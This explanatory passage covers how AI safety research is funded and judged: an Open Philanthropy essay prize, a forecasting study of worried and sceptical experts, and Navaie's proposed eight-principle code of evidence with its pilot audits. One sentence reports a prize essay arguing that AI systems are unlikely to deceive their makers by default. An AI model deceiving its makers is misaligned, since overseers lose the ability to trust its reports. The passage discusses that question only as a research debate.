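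A funder can check whether its money favours views it already holds by paying people who disagree with it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays likely to change its staff's minds about AI. Several winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than the staff believed. One claimed that AI systems were very unlikely to deceive their makers by default. The prizes gave sceptics a reason to write, but Open Philanthropy still chose the winners.

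The Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them study each other's arguments for about two months. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at about 0.12%. Both groups ended close to where they had started, which makes it harder to believe that the sceptics disagreed only because they had never heard the arguments.

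It would be easier to study how funders choose projects if they published the applications they reject. Manifund already posts proposals publicly, including some that never receive funding. Larger funders would have to protect applicants from embarrassment, perhaps by removing names or waiting several years.

Better rules for evidence could help with silence and exaggerated results. In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of eight principles for AI safety research, including independent verification and a clear account of what remains uncertain. Reviewers would score a paper on each principle at one of three levels. Four levels of disclosure would cover dangerous or commercially secret evidence, so that a company could not use secrecy to escape all checking. The code includes seven measures against people who follow the rules only on paper, but it does not certify that any system is safe.

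His pilot study of ten papers, in which he had found no independent checks, also revealed other gaps that such rules could fill.

| What Navaie looked for | Papers that had it |
|---|---|
| Results for the worst cases or for deliberate attacks | 4 of 10 |
| Adequate openness about methods and materials | 1 of 10 |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 |

A larger study, with two people scoring the papers, is in progress.

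The code has had only a small trial. Navaie reports an audit of eight published papers in which agreement between scorers reached 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance alone would have produced agreement half the time, the scorers agreed on about 90% of the scores. Grant reviewers usually agree far less. The audit shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but nobody has yet shown that research done under the code is more reliable.

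Navaie also sees why researchers might not adopt it on their own. A group that waits for outsiders to verify its results will publish later than rivals that don't, and may lose the credit and the next grant. A funder that provides most of the field's money could remove much of this disadvantage by requiring the same of every group it supports. AI companies, which don't need its grants, could still publish first and choose what to leave out.
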